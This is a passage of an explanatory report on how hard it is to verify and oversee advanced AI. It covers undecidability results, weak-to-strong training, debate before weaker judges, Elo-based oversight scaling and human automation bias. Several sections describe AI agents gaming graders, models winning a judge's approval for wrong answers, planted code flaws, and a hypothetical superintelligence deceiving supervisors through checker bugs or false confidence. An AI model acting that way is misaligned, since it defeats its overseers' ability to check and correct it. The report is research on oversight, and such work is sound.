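Alfonseca and colleagues used the busy beaver problem to illustrate the practical difficulty. One version of the problem asks which Turing machine (a very simple imaginary computer) with a given number of internal states runs longest before stopping. To answer this, mathematicians have to determine which machines of that size ever stop. In 2021 they had the answer only for machines with up to four states, and they had been unable to determine whether about 40 five-state machines ever stop. One expert had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the answer for five states.

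*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that, of the nearly 17 trillion possible machines, the longest-running one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. The team showed that only 181,385,789 of the machines needed examining. Since no method works for every machine, they wrote many methods, each covering a large family. Thirteen machines still needed individual proofs. One of these behaves chaotically for more than 10⁵¹ steps before settling into an endless loop.

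This is an example of completely solving a restricted version of a problem that is impossible to solve in general. It also shows how quickly such problems get harder. Mathematicians needed about forty years to get from four states to five, and in 2025 there were six-state machines that nobody could prove would stop or run forever. A 25-state machine can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, a 1742 claim about prime numbers, and stop only if it finds one. Alfonseca and colleagues note that the method needed to settle these questions must become more complex, without limit, as the machines get larger. Unlike the basic theorem, this suggests that a checker with fixed abilities would fall behind as the systems it checked grew.

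Developers might avoid the problem by building only systems they know how to check. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes assembling AI systems from parts with proven properties and requiring every system to stop after a limited number of steps. If a system always stops and its inputs have a fixed length, someone could in principle test every input. There are about a million possible inputs of 20 bits, but about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of 300 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Being able to check a system in principle may therefore be of no practical use.

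*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes a less demanding method. A second program, the judge, examines each answer before anyone sees it and replaces any it rejects with a safe one. This guarantees that every answer meets the judge's standard, although the replacements may be useless. But the guarantee covers only single answers. An AI agent runs the same model repeatedly, and a series of individually acceptable answers may add up to a result the judge never checked. The agent may also run forever unless designers limit the number of steps, which also limits what it can do.

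Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment, but proves that no general method can determine whether a system that rewrites itself will keep a safety property after its next modification. He argues that having another AI do the checking would not solve this problem, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would also be a general AI and would need auditing itself.

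This result, too, is about every possible modification. Developers could refuse any change that lacked a proof of safety, and a system could still improve in ways that allowed such proofs. Gumbau Mezquita regards these restrictions as real sacrifices because they give up some of the system's generality, or some speed or certainty. A company would sacrifice the most if its rivals accepted unproven changes. If a system produced a new version every day and each proof took a month, the company would have to choose between using unchecked versions and falling further behind.

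### Why checking can be easier than finding

A weak checker can sometimes verify the work of a much stronger problem-solver, and formal proof is the best example. Each line of a formal proof is either a starting assumption or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Suppose ten steps are possible at every line and the shortest proof of some theorem has 20 lines. A blind search might have to try up to 10²⁰ sequences, but a checker has to examine only 20 lines and needs no insight into how anyone found the proof.

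The busy beaver problem shows how much this can help. In 1983 the mathematician Allen Brady published the answer for four states. He had examined the last unsettled machines by reading long printouts and reported that he was satisfied none would ever stop, so readers had to trust his judgement. In 2003 a programmer, Georgi Georgiev, claimed to have settled all but 43 of the five-state machines, but others found this hard to confirm because his program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code.

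Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, has verified the 2025 proof and Brady's answer for four states. One of the main contributors to the 2025 proof uses the pseudonym mxdys, and the proof for one machine is almost 7,000 lines long. Nobody has to know who mxdys is or follow all those lines, because Coq has checked them. People can rely on proofs written by AI for the same reason. They still have to trust the checker, and a superintelligence that wanted to deceive them might look for a bug in it. But many people can inspect one openly published checker and then use it on any number of proofs.

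A proof checker confirms only the statement it is given. Suppose a company asks an AI to write a program that sorts lists of names, and a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name and returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The company should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input. This mistake is easy to spot in a one-line requirement but would be much harder to spot in a thousand-page one, especially if an AI had written that too.

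The busy beaver statement is short and relies on an agreed definition of what it means for a machine to stop. Nobody has an equally exact definition of what it means for a machine not to harm people. The harm theorem avoids this problem by assuming the program contains one clearly labelled harmful operation. In the 2024 version of their paper, Melo and colleagues likewise assume a correct judge, and say that defining one would be the main difficulty in practice. Even with a perfect definition, a safety proof would also need an accurate description of the world, just as a proof that a bridge will not fall down needs the correct strength for the steel.

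A formal check also cannot show that a goal was wise. Someone could prove that Wiener's war machine always plays to win under the rules its programmers gave it, or that a lending program applies a bank's policy to every applicant without error, but people would still have to judge for themselves whether the rules were right or the policy fair. Many of the decisions they might want to give a superintelligence, such as how to reform an economy, come with no proof. Researchers have tried to make such decisions easier to check by having AI systems argue with each other in front of a weaker judge.

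### When more decisions mean more harm

Simple arithmetic shows how far better systems can make up for overloaded reviewers. Suppose that an office's reviewers can check 100 decisions a day and catch every error they see. The system they watch makes N decisions a day and gets a fraction e of them wrong. If the reviewers choose which decisions to check at random, and N is at least 100, the average number of errors that slip through each day is:

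(N − 100) × e

| Decisions a day | Error rate | Decisions nobody checks | Errors that slip through each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | About 0.02% | 900 | 0.2 |

When the office goes from 120 decisions to 1,000, its workload grows about eightfold, but the number of unchecked decisions grows 45-fold. Even if the system's error rate falls tenfold, more than four times as many errors get through. To get back to 0.2 errors a day, the error rate has to fall 45-fold. The proportional increase in unchecked decisions is steepest when volume first exceeds what the reviewers can handle. Going from 1,000 decisions to 10,000 multiplies the unchecked ones by only 11.

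Besides the total, the rate of uncaught errors per decision is a reasonable measure. With 120 decisions and a 1% error rate, about one decision in 600 is an uncaught error. With 1,000 decisions and a 0.1% error rate, it is about one in 1,100. Each applicant is safer than before, even though the office as a whole does more harm. If the extra decisions are valuable, such as diagnoses for patients who would otherwise have gone undiagnosed, people might reasonably prefer the larger system.

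Real reviewers miss some errors, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that automation bias can turn oversight into a formality. If reviewers catch only half of the errors in the decisions they check, 0.7 errors a day get through at 120 decisions a day and 9.5 at 1,000. Both figures are worse than with perfect reviewers, but the increase is about 14-fold instead of 45-fold, because imperfect reviewers already miss more errors at the lower volume.

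Decisions that are harder to review have the same effect as more decisions. If each case takes five times as long to understand, the reviewers can check only 20 a day instead of 100. At 120 decisions a day and a 1% error rate, one error a day goes undetected instead of 0.2, although the system is no faster and no less accurate.

A good filter can help as much as a better system. At 1,000 decisions a day and a 1% error rate, the system makes ten errors. If software could choose the 100 decisions for review so well that they included 98% of the errors, only 0.2 errors a day would escape review, the same as at the start. This works only if errors look different from correct decisions, so it would fail if the system hid its errors or if they looked reasonable to the filter too.

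The office could also hold the system to 120 decisions a day, but it would then give up the other 880.

If each error does as much damage as before, total harm rises when the number of unchecked decisions grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. If unchecked decisions grow 45-fold and the error rate falls a hundredfold, total harm drops by over half. But if the office also trusts the more accurate system with bigger decisions, so that each error does three times as much damage, total harm rises by about a third.

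## Experiments in which weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones

Reviewers will miss errors they cannot recognise, even if there are plenty of them and they have plenty of time. Nobody can yet measure how often people would miss a superintelligence's errors, so researchers study a weak AI model overseeing a stronger one. The weak model stands in for the human overseer, and the stronger one for the superintelligence. The researchers choose tasks whose answers they know but the overseer may not, so they can count the mistakes the overseer misses. They can also try other pairs of models to see what happens as the gap in ability widens. These experiments mostly test oversight of work that is too difficult for the overseer, and provide little evidence about work that arrives too fast or in too great a volume.

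### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what might happen once AI models outgrow the people who rate their answers during training. They trained a small model to do a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on the correct answers. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

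PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the small model's score, "student" is the large model's score after learning from the small model, and "ceiling" is the large model's score after learning from correct answers. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the PGR is 0.5. If the large model did no better than the small one, the PGR would be 0.

When researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when they also trained it to make confident predictions. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already learned much of what such tasks require from its earlier training, so the weaker model's labels only have to bring that ability out. The methods did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the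 task closest to how developers align their models.

The experiment may make the problem look easier than it is. GPT-4 had learned from text written by people who could do these tasks, but no such text exists for tasks that only a superintelligence could do. A future model may also be very good at imitating human judgement, including its errors, whereas GPT-4's training did little to teach it the errors of a much smaller model.

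In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this research problem to AI agents (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Two human researchers had reached a PGR of at most 0.23 after spending seven days adjusting existing methods on a set of chatbot preferences. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. One of the agents' methods also worked on mathematics and coding, but another worked on mathematics and failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem, some of which the researchers had not anticipated. Progress was fast partly because a computer could grade every attempt against known answers, which will not be possible for questions that only a superintelligence can answer.

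A weak model may be more useful if it has an easier job. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes having it criticise the strong model's answers instead of labelling examples or judging which answers are right. The strong model improved on tests of reasoning and alignment, both when it used the criticisms to revise its answers and when it trained on them.

### Debates before a weaker judge

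In another approach, two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker model decides which is right. Each debater is meant to expose flaws the judge would have missed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine sets of questions. It compared debate with letting the judge answer alone and with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

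Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is probably easy to beat. Debate also beat the judge's own answers when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. Otherwise, it helped little or not at all. In another version, the strong model chose which answer to defend. A lone consultant was equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong, but judges were better at noticing a wrong answer in a debate.

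Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate works. One model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge gave a verdict. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong answers. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said.

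In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the arguments without checking them. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. This resembles automation bias in people. With only five pairings, the conditions are only a plausible hypothesis. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than from further rounds of argument.

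Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate helped human judges but had mixed effects on newer AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Adding judges did not reliably help. In one experiment, the researchers gave about half the judges on each panel false beliefs before the panel's discussion. The discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% on panels of seven judges drawn from several models, but did not help panels of seven copies of the same model.

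All these experiments used debate to judge finished answers, but its main purpose is to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using only a weaker judge's verdicts. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the model kept its accuracy. The model's best score was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when trained on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on correct answers.

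The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point improvement because, when nobody knows the right answers, developers cannot tell when a model has started to get worse and should stop training. But in early trials of debate, the critic persuaded the judge nearly every time by writing longer and longer objections, until the researchers limited how many words it could use. These limits may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

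Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and the model it oversaw had similar designs and training, so people overseeing a superintelligence might fail in quite different ways. The experiments would resemble real oversight more closely if developers used each generation of AI to judge the next. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight methods in production.

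### How the odds change with ability

In chess, Elo ratings turn the difference between two players' skill into a prediction of who will win. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used them to estimate how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop another system from getting past it. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as the system under oversight. Write G for the overseer's rating and H for the other system's rating. The overseer's chance of winning is:

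P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The overseer wins half the time if the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time if it is rated 400 points lower.

A generally capable model is not necessarily good at oversight, so Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play properly, then rise in a straight line as general ability increases, and eventually level off. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two perfect players always draw, so further intelligence makes no difference. Skill at a simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly followed this pattern.

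The slope of the rising part measures how much general ability helps. With a slope of 1, a model that gains 100 points of general ability gains 100 points of skill at the game. In debate and in a simulation of controlling an AI, overseers improved as their general ability rose, while the systems they oversaw stayed at about the same level. In a social deduction game, where players try to identify a hidden opponent, both sides improved but the overseers improved faster.

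Code review showed the opposite pattern. General ability helped the model that planted a hidden flaw more than it helped the reviewer looking for it. This may be less alarming than it sounds because, although more capable models were better at producing flaws that worked, those flaws were no harder to detect.

These slopes suggest that if overseers and the systems they watch became more capable by equal amounts, oversight would get easier in three of the games and harder in code review. Human overseers could not count on keeping up, because AI systems may improve much faster than people do.

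### Supervising in several steps

People might avoid a large gap in ability by using a trusted model to supervise a slightly stronger one, then using that one to supervise the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and calculate how many steps give the best chance of success. They assume that every step has to succeed, so they multiply the chances of each step together. Burns and colleagues found a similar approach useful on chess puzzles, where intermediate models helped to transfer knowledge from a weak model to a stronger one.

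Write a for the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, s for the gap in their skill at the game, and n for the number of steps. If both slopes are 1, the chance that every step succeeds is:

P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((s − a + a/n)/400))]ⁿ

Suppose the final system is 500 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability and 300 points ahead at the game. With a slope of 1, a system 500 points less able than the final one would also be 500 points less skilled at the game. It would match the first overseer in general ability but be 200 points behind at the game, so this game favours the overseer when the two are equally able. With n equal steps, each system is 500/n points more able than its overseer, so its lead at the game is 500/n − 200 points.

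| Number of steps | System's lead over its overseer at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 points | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 points | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 10 | −150 points | 70.3% | 3.0% |

Going from one step to two nearly triples the chance that each step succeeds, which more than makes up for needing both to succeed. A third step raises that chance much less and adds another opportunity to fail. No single step, however small, can have more than a 76% chance of success, because that is the overseer's chance against a system no more able than itself, so a very long chain would almost certainly fail somewhere.

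In games that favour the overseer more strongly, adding steps can raise the overall chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. If the game favours the other system even when the two are equally able, a single step appears to be best. Breaking a large gap in ability into smaller ones therefore helps only when overseers have enough of an advantage over systems of similar ability.

Engels and colleagues then used the measured slopes to estimate the chance of success in each game, given a 400-point gap in general ability and the best number of steps for that game.

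| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds | Chance if the players act at random | Who gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 50% | Overseer |
| Social deduction game | 13.5% | Almost none | Overseer |
| Code review | 10.0% | Almost none | System under oversight |
| Simulated scenario | 9.4% | Almost none | Overseer |

Debate looks by far the safest of the games, but oversight there would succeed only slightly more often than chance. In the other games, it would fail about nine times out of ten. The estimated success rates generally fall as the stronger system's lead over its overseer grows, which supports the claim that superintelligence makes risks worse when work is difficult to judge.

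The exact percentages are much less certain than this general pattern. The 14 models ranged from 1103 to 1377 points in general ability, a spread of only 274 points. To get figures for a 400-point gap, the researchers extended the fitted lines beyond anything they tested and assumed that skill does not level off. The models date from early 2025 or before and are far less capable than those of late 2026. Chatbot Arena is also a rough measure of general ability, because people may vote for an answer they like over one that shows more intelligence.

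The games are simple too. The models in the simulated scenario were playing roles, and a model that describes a clever plan might be unable to carry it out. A model told to act as an opponent may also behave differently from one that has learned to be deceptive. For debate, each of the four question sets had only 20 items, and on one set, judges with greater general ability did hardly any better.

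Nested oversight adds the assumption that winning a game at one step produces a model trustworthy enough to oversee the next. Real steps might also affect each other, because a flaw that one overseer missed could make the next overseer unreliable, or a later overseer might catch it. Even a good chain would have to keep working each time it was used. If each use carried a 10% risk of permanently losing control, the chance of having lost it would exceed 50% after seven uses.

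### Experts who can only rule answers out

Any chain of supervision has to start with someone who can judge something reliably. This is difficult when a question spans several fields and no single expert can answer it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) suggests asking each expert only about their own field. For example, a heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient, but may be certain that it is not heart disease.

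Suppose that an AI system has to choose between K possible answers, each belonging to a different field. For each question, the researchers pick one field at random and ask its expert whether the answer lies there. If the expert says no, that rules out one option. Write q for how often the AI avoids the option that the expert has ruled out. Its accuracy is then approximately:

Accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

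With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time is right about 70% of the time. It answers wrongly about 30% of the time, and the expert happens to have ruled out that wrong answer in a third of those cases.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on questions with known answers, using those answers to simulate the experts. On medical exam questions, estimates from 300 rejections averaged 92.67% for one model, compared with its score of 92.66% on the full set of correct answers. The method was less dependable on other tests. On a broader test, its average was within a point of the full score, but individual estimates varied widely. On a small set of company reports from 16 industries, it estimated the model's accuracy at about 11%, compared with 19% from a sample of correct answers. Combining rejections with some correct answers made the estimates steadier. AI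 systems could also use this kind of feedback to improve how they worked through problems.

Partitioned supervision requires questions with a fixed list of options, and experts who make few mistakes about their own fields. It could make difficult work easier to check when people have the necessary knowledge between them but no one person has enough of it. It would not help if the right answer were beyond every expert. It also needs more human judgements, because a rejection carries less information than a correct answer. With four options and a system that is right 70% of the time, it takes about 386 rejections to match the precision of 100 correct answers.

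## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

Unlike an AI model that stands in for them, human overseers get bored and forget how to do a job once a machine has taken it over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how these problems affect the operators of factories, power plants and aircraft.

### The ironies of automation

Designers often automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave the operators to deal with whatever the machine cannot. The operators must then watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

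Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine run a plant may handle the controls like a beginner. He has to take over when the process is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than usual. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that much time.

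Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Managers can require operators to log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge wrote that if a computer is in charge because human judgement is not good enough, the operator has "an impossible task", with no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept.

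Her final irony was that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. She recommended simulators, or letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time every shift. She thought only an automatic response could handle failures that unfold within seconds, and that engineers should not build the plant if they could not make that response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

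None of this shows that automation does more harm than good overall. If a system makes ten errors in a thousand decisions and an alert supervisor catches nine, one gets through. If a better system makes only one error in a thousand decisions, at most one gets through, even if the supervisor has stopped paying attention. That error could still do great damage if nobody left at the plant knows how to recover from it.

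### Teams that do worse than the machine alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

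The average conceals a large split. Where people were better than the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI would have done without them (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both results using the same experimental design and equally accurate AI systems:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
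| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, when a machine outpaces people, they lose both the ability to do the job and the ability to tell when the machine has done it badly. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) describes earlier face-matching studies in which people with AI help were no more accurate than the AI alone.

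In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Teams of people and AI seemed to do better at creating things such as text or images than at choosing between fixed options, although the gain on creative tasks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

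These experiments may underestimate what people can learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants were told the right answers as they went along. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks. When participants saw the AI's explanations but not the right answers, teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.31). When participants saw both, teams tended to do better (g = 0.30), but this estimate rests on few results and is compatible with no gain. None of the experiments varied the feedback deliberately, so something else may explain the difference. Still, people plausibly cannot learn when to trust a machine unless they find out when it was wrong,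 and they would find out too late for decisions whose effects take years to appear.

### Sending people the doubtful cases

If people help most where they are better than the AI, one solution is to give them those cases and leave the rest to the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to users, and trained fact-checkers established which were accurate. They then built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

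The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers recruited people online without selecting them for fact-checking skill. Individually, these people were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time (84.7% according to the paper's appendix). But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

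Jain and colleagues next looked for the best way to help people with the doubtful sentences. One group worked alone, and nine others saw various parts of the AI's output. The table compares three of the groups. The figure of about 45% is calculated from the other figures.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
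| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

When the AI gave a verdict with reasons, people tended to accept it whether or not it was right, a tendency called automation bias. The AI was wrong about 40% of the time on these sentences, so its bad advice cancelled most of the benefit of its good advice. With quotations, people had to reach their own conclusions, and a quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

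Automation bias was hard to remove. The researchers warned participants that the AI could be mistaken, and in one version offered to double their hourly pay if they were accurate enough, but participants still followed its wrong verdicts. Showing them two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, as in a debate, prevented this. But their overall accuracy was 64.9%, no better than without help, perhaps because there was so much to read that they ignored the arguments.

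In a follow-up experiment, Jain and colleagues collected enough ratings to take a majority vote among people who saw only the evidence. Combining the majority verdicts with the AI's raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Earlier participants could take part again, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

A later round of experiments supports this suspicion. By then, people working alone were right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Combining the AI with unaided people raised accuracy to 90.3%, and showing those people the evidence the AI had selected made a negligible difference, at 90.5%. They had probably become good enough at finding and weighing evidence that the AI's selection added little. The AI's verdicts could still mislead people. On the doubtful sentences, people who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, were right 70.0% of the time,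 compared with 74.1% for people working alone.

The method also misses errors that the AI makes confidently. The AI made about 236 errors, and roughly 125 of them were on sentences that nobody checked because the AI's confidence was high. Even perfect human checkers would therefore have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

How much people have to review depends on how well a system's confidence reveals its errors. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on audits of patient records. Two agents were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To raise accuracy to 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one agent's cases but only 29.6% of the other's.

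### Doctors who work with AI

The strongest evidence that AI can help skilled people comes from medicine. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews trials in which doctors used AI to detect disease. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists. It also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% without raising the share of healthy women who got a false alarm. In a colonoscopy trial, software that points out possible growths raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In these tasks, the software points to something the doctor can then examine.

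AI help with open-ended diagnosis has been less successful. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and others only the usual resources. According to Sánchez, the doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so most of its advantage was lost when doctors decided how to use its answers.

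Sánchez also describes smaller studies of automation bias. Mammogram readers became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and wrong advice from a language model misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. Doctors may be more independent in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes a trial in real clinics, where researchers could not reliably tell which doctors had a chatbot's help by reading their notes. The doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments, but this does not show whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

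The evidence on loss of skill is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After AI became routine, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without it, down from 28.4% before. But Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The heavier workload might explain the decline.

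Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rates before and after AI use were about the same. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. AI therefore caused no detectable loss of skill and no lasting gain.

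The Norwegian trial is reassuring about limited use of AI by people who already know the job. Most of the doctors performed only about 100 to 300 examinations with AI, and all had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Bainbridge was more worried about later operators, because she thought automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later ones would never have a chance to acquire.

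### Whether supervising AI agents wears people down

A doctor who uses AI during a colonoscopy still performs the whole examination, but someone who supervises an AI agent may do none of the work and spend the day approving what it proposes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that such "oversight degrades the overseer" by damaging the abilities that supervision requires.

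Some researchers reason that agents produce plans, explanations and actions faster than people can review them. Users who get repeated approval requests stop reading closely. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice at it and come to understand it less. Training could make this worse. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a system has done well, so if tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users will have even less reason to look carefully.

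Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who supervise coding agents. Some assumed that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also cite, as initial evidence, research that found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. Finally, they point to findings that users prefer and trust models that are too quick to agree with them.

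This evidence makes the argument plausible but does not establish it. Much of it concerns people who use AI for their own work, and it does not directly measure whether months of supervising agents make someone worse at catching errors. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop only as a potential one. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, people became better at checking facts with practice, even though many had AI help, but they judged every sentence themselves. Supervision may make people worse at catching errors mainly when it consists of approving work they no longer do.

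Many of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would keep supervisors doing some of that work. Supervisors could record their own decision before seeing the agent's, and regularly do the job without AI. Agents could stop for explicit approval before any action with serious consequences, and present related actions together so that people can judge them as a whole. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. They could also plant errors to test whether supervisors are still paying attention. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures because operators would stop trusting it, so employers would have to plant errors sparingly. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to make them think harder.

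Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that people can evaluate a search result before acting on it, whereas an agent is already carrying out a multi-step plan. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' experiments did adapt, but the AI they worked with was not improving.

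### Supervising a system that is better at everything

Like the experiments on AI overseers, these studies work only if somebody knows the right answers, and nobody would know them for questions that only a superintelligence could answer. For this reason, Jain and colleagues expect realistic experiments to become harder as AI improves.

Their method also needs cases in which people do better than the machine, and a confidence score that identifies those cases. With a superintelligence, there might be few of them. If it were trying to deceive its supervisors, its confidence score would be unreliable, because it could report high confidence in a harmful plan. Showing people only evidence would also be less safe, since the system could choose accurate but misleading quotations. The AI in these experiments made mistakes, but it was not trying to deceive anyone.

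If the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found continued, adding a human to a superintelligence would usually make its decisions worse. Even so, a supervisor who lowers average accuracy by wrongly overruling one good decision in a hundred may well be worth having if they also stop the one decision in a million that would cause a catastrophe. Experiments with a few hundred tasks cannot measure protection against such rare errors. Jain and colleagues also argue for keeping people involved because human values change and an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

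The experiments also provide little evidence about speed. Jain and colleagues' participants averaged about 2.4 to 4.6 minutes per sentence, depending on the round of experiments. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after certain promotions. With less time, they search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. These examiners were experienced and were reviewing applications that people could understand.

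## What has happened where AI systems already outpace their overseers

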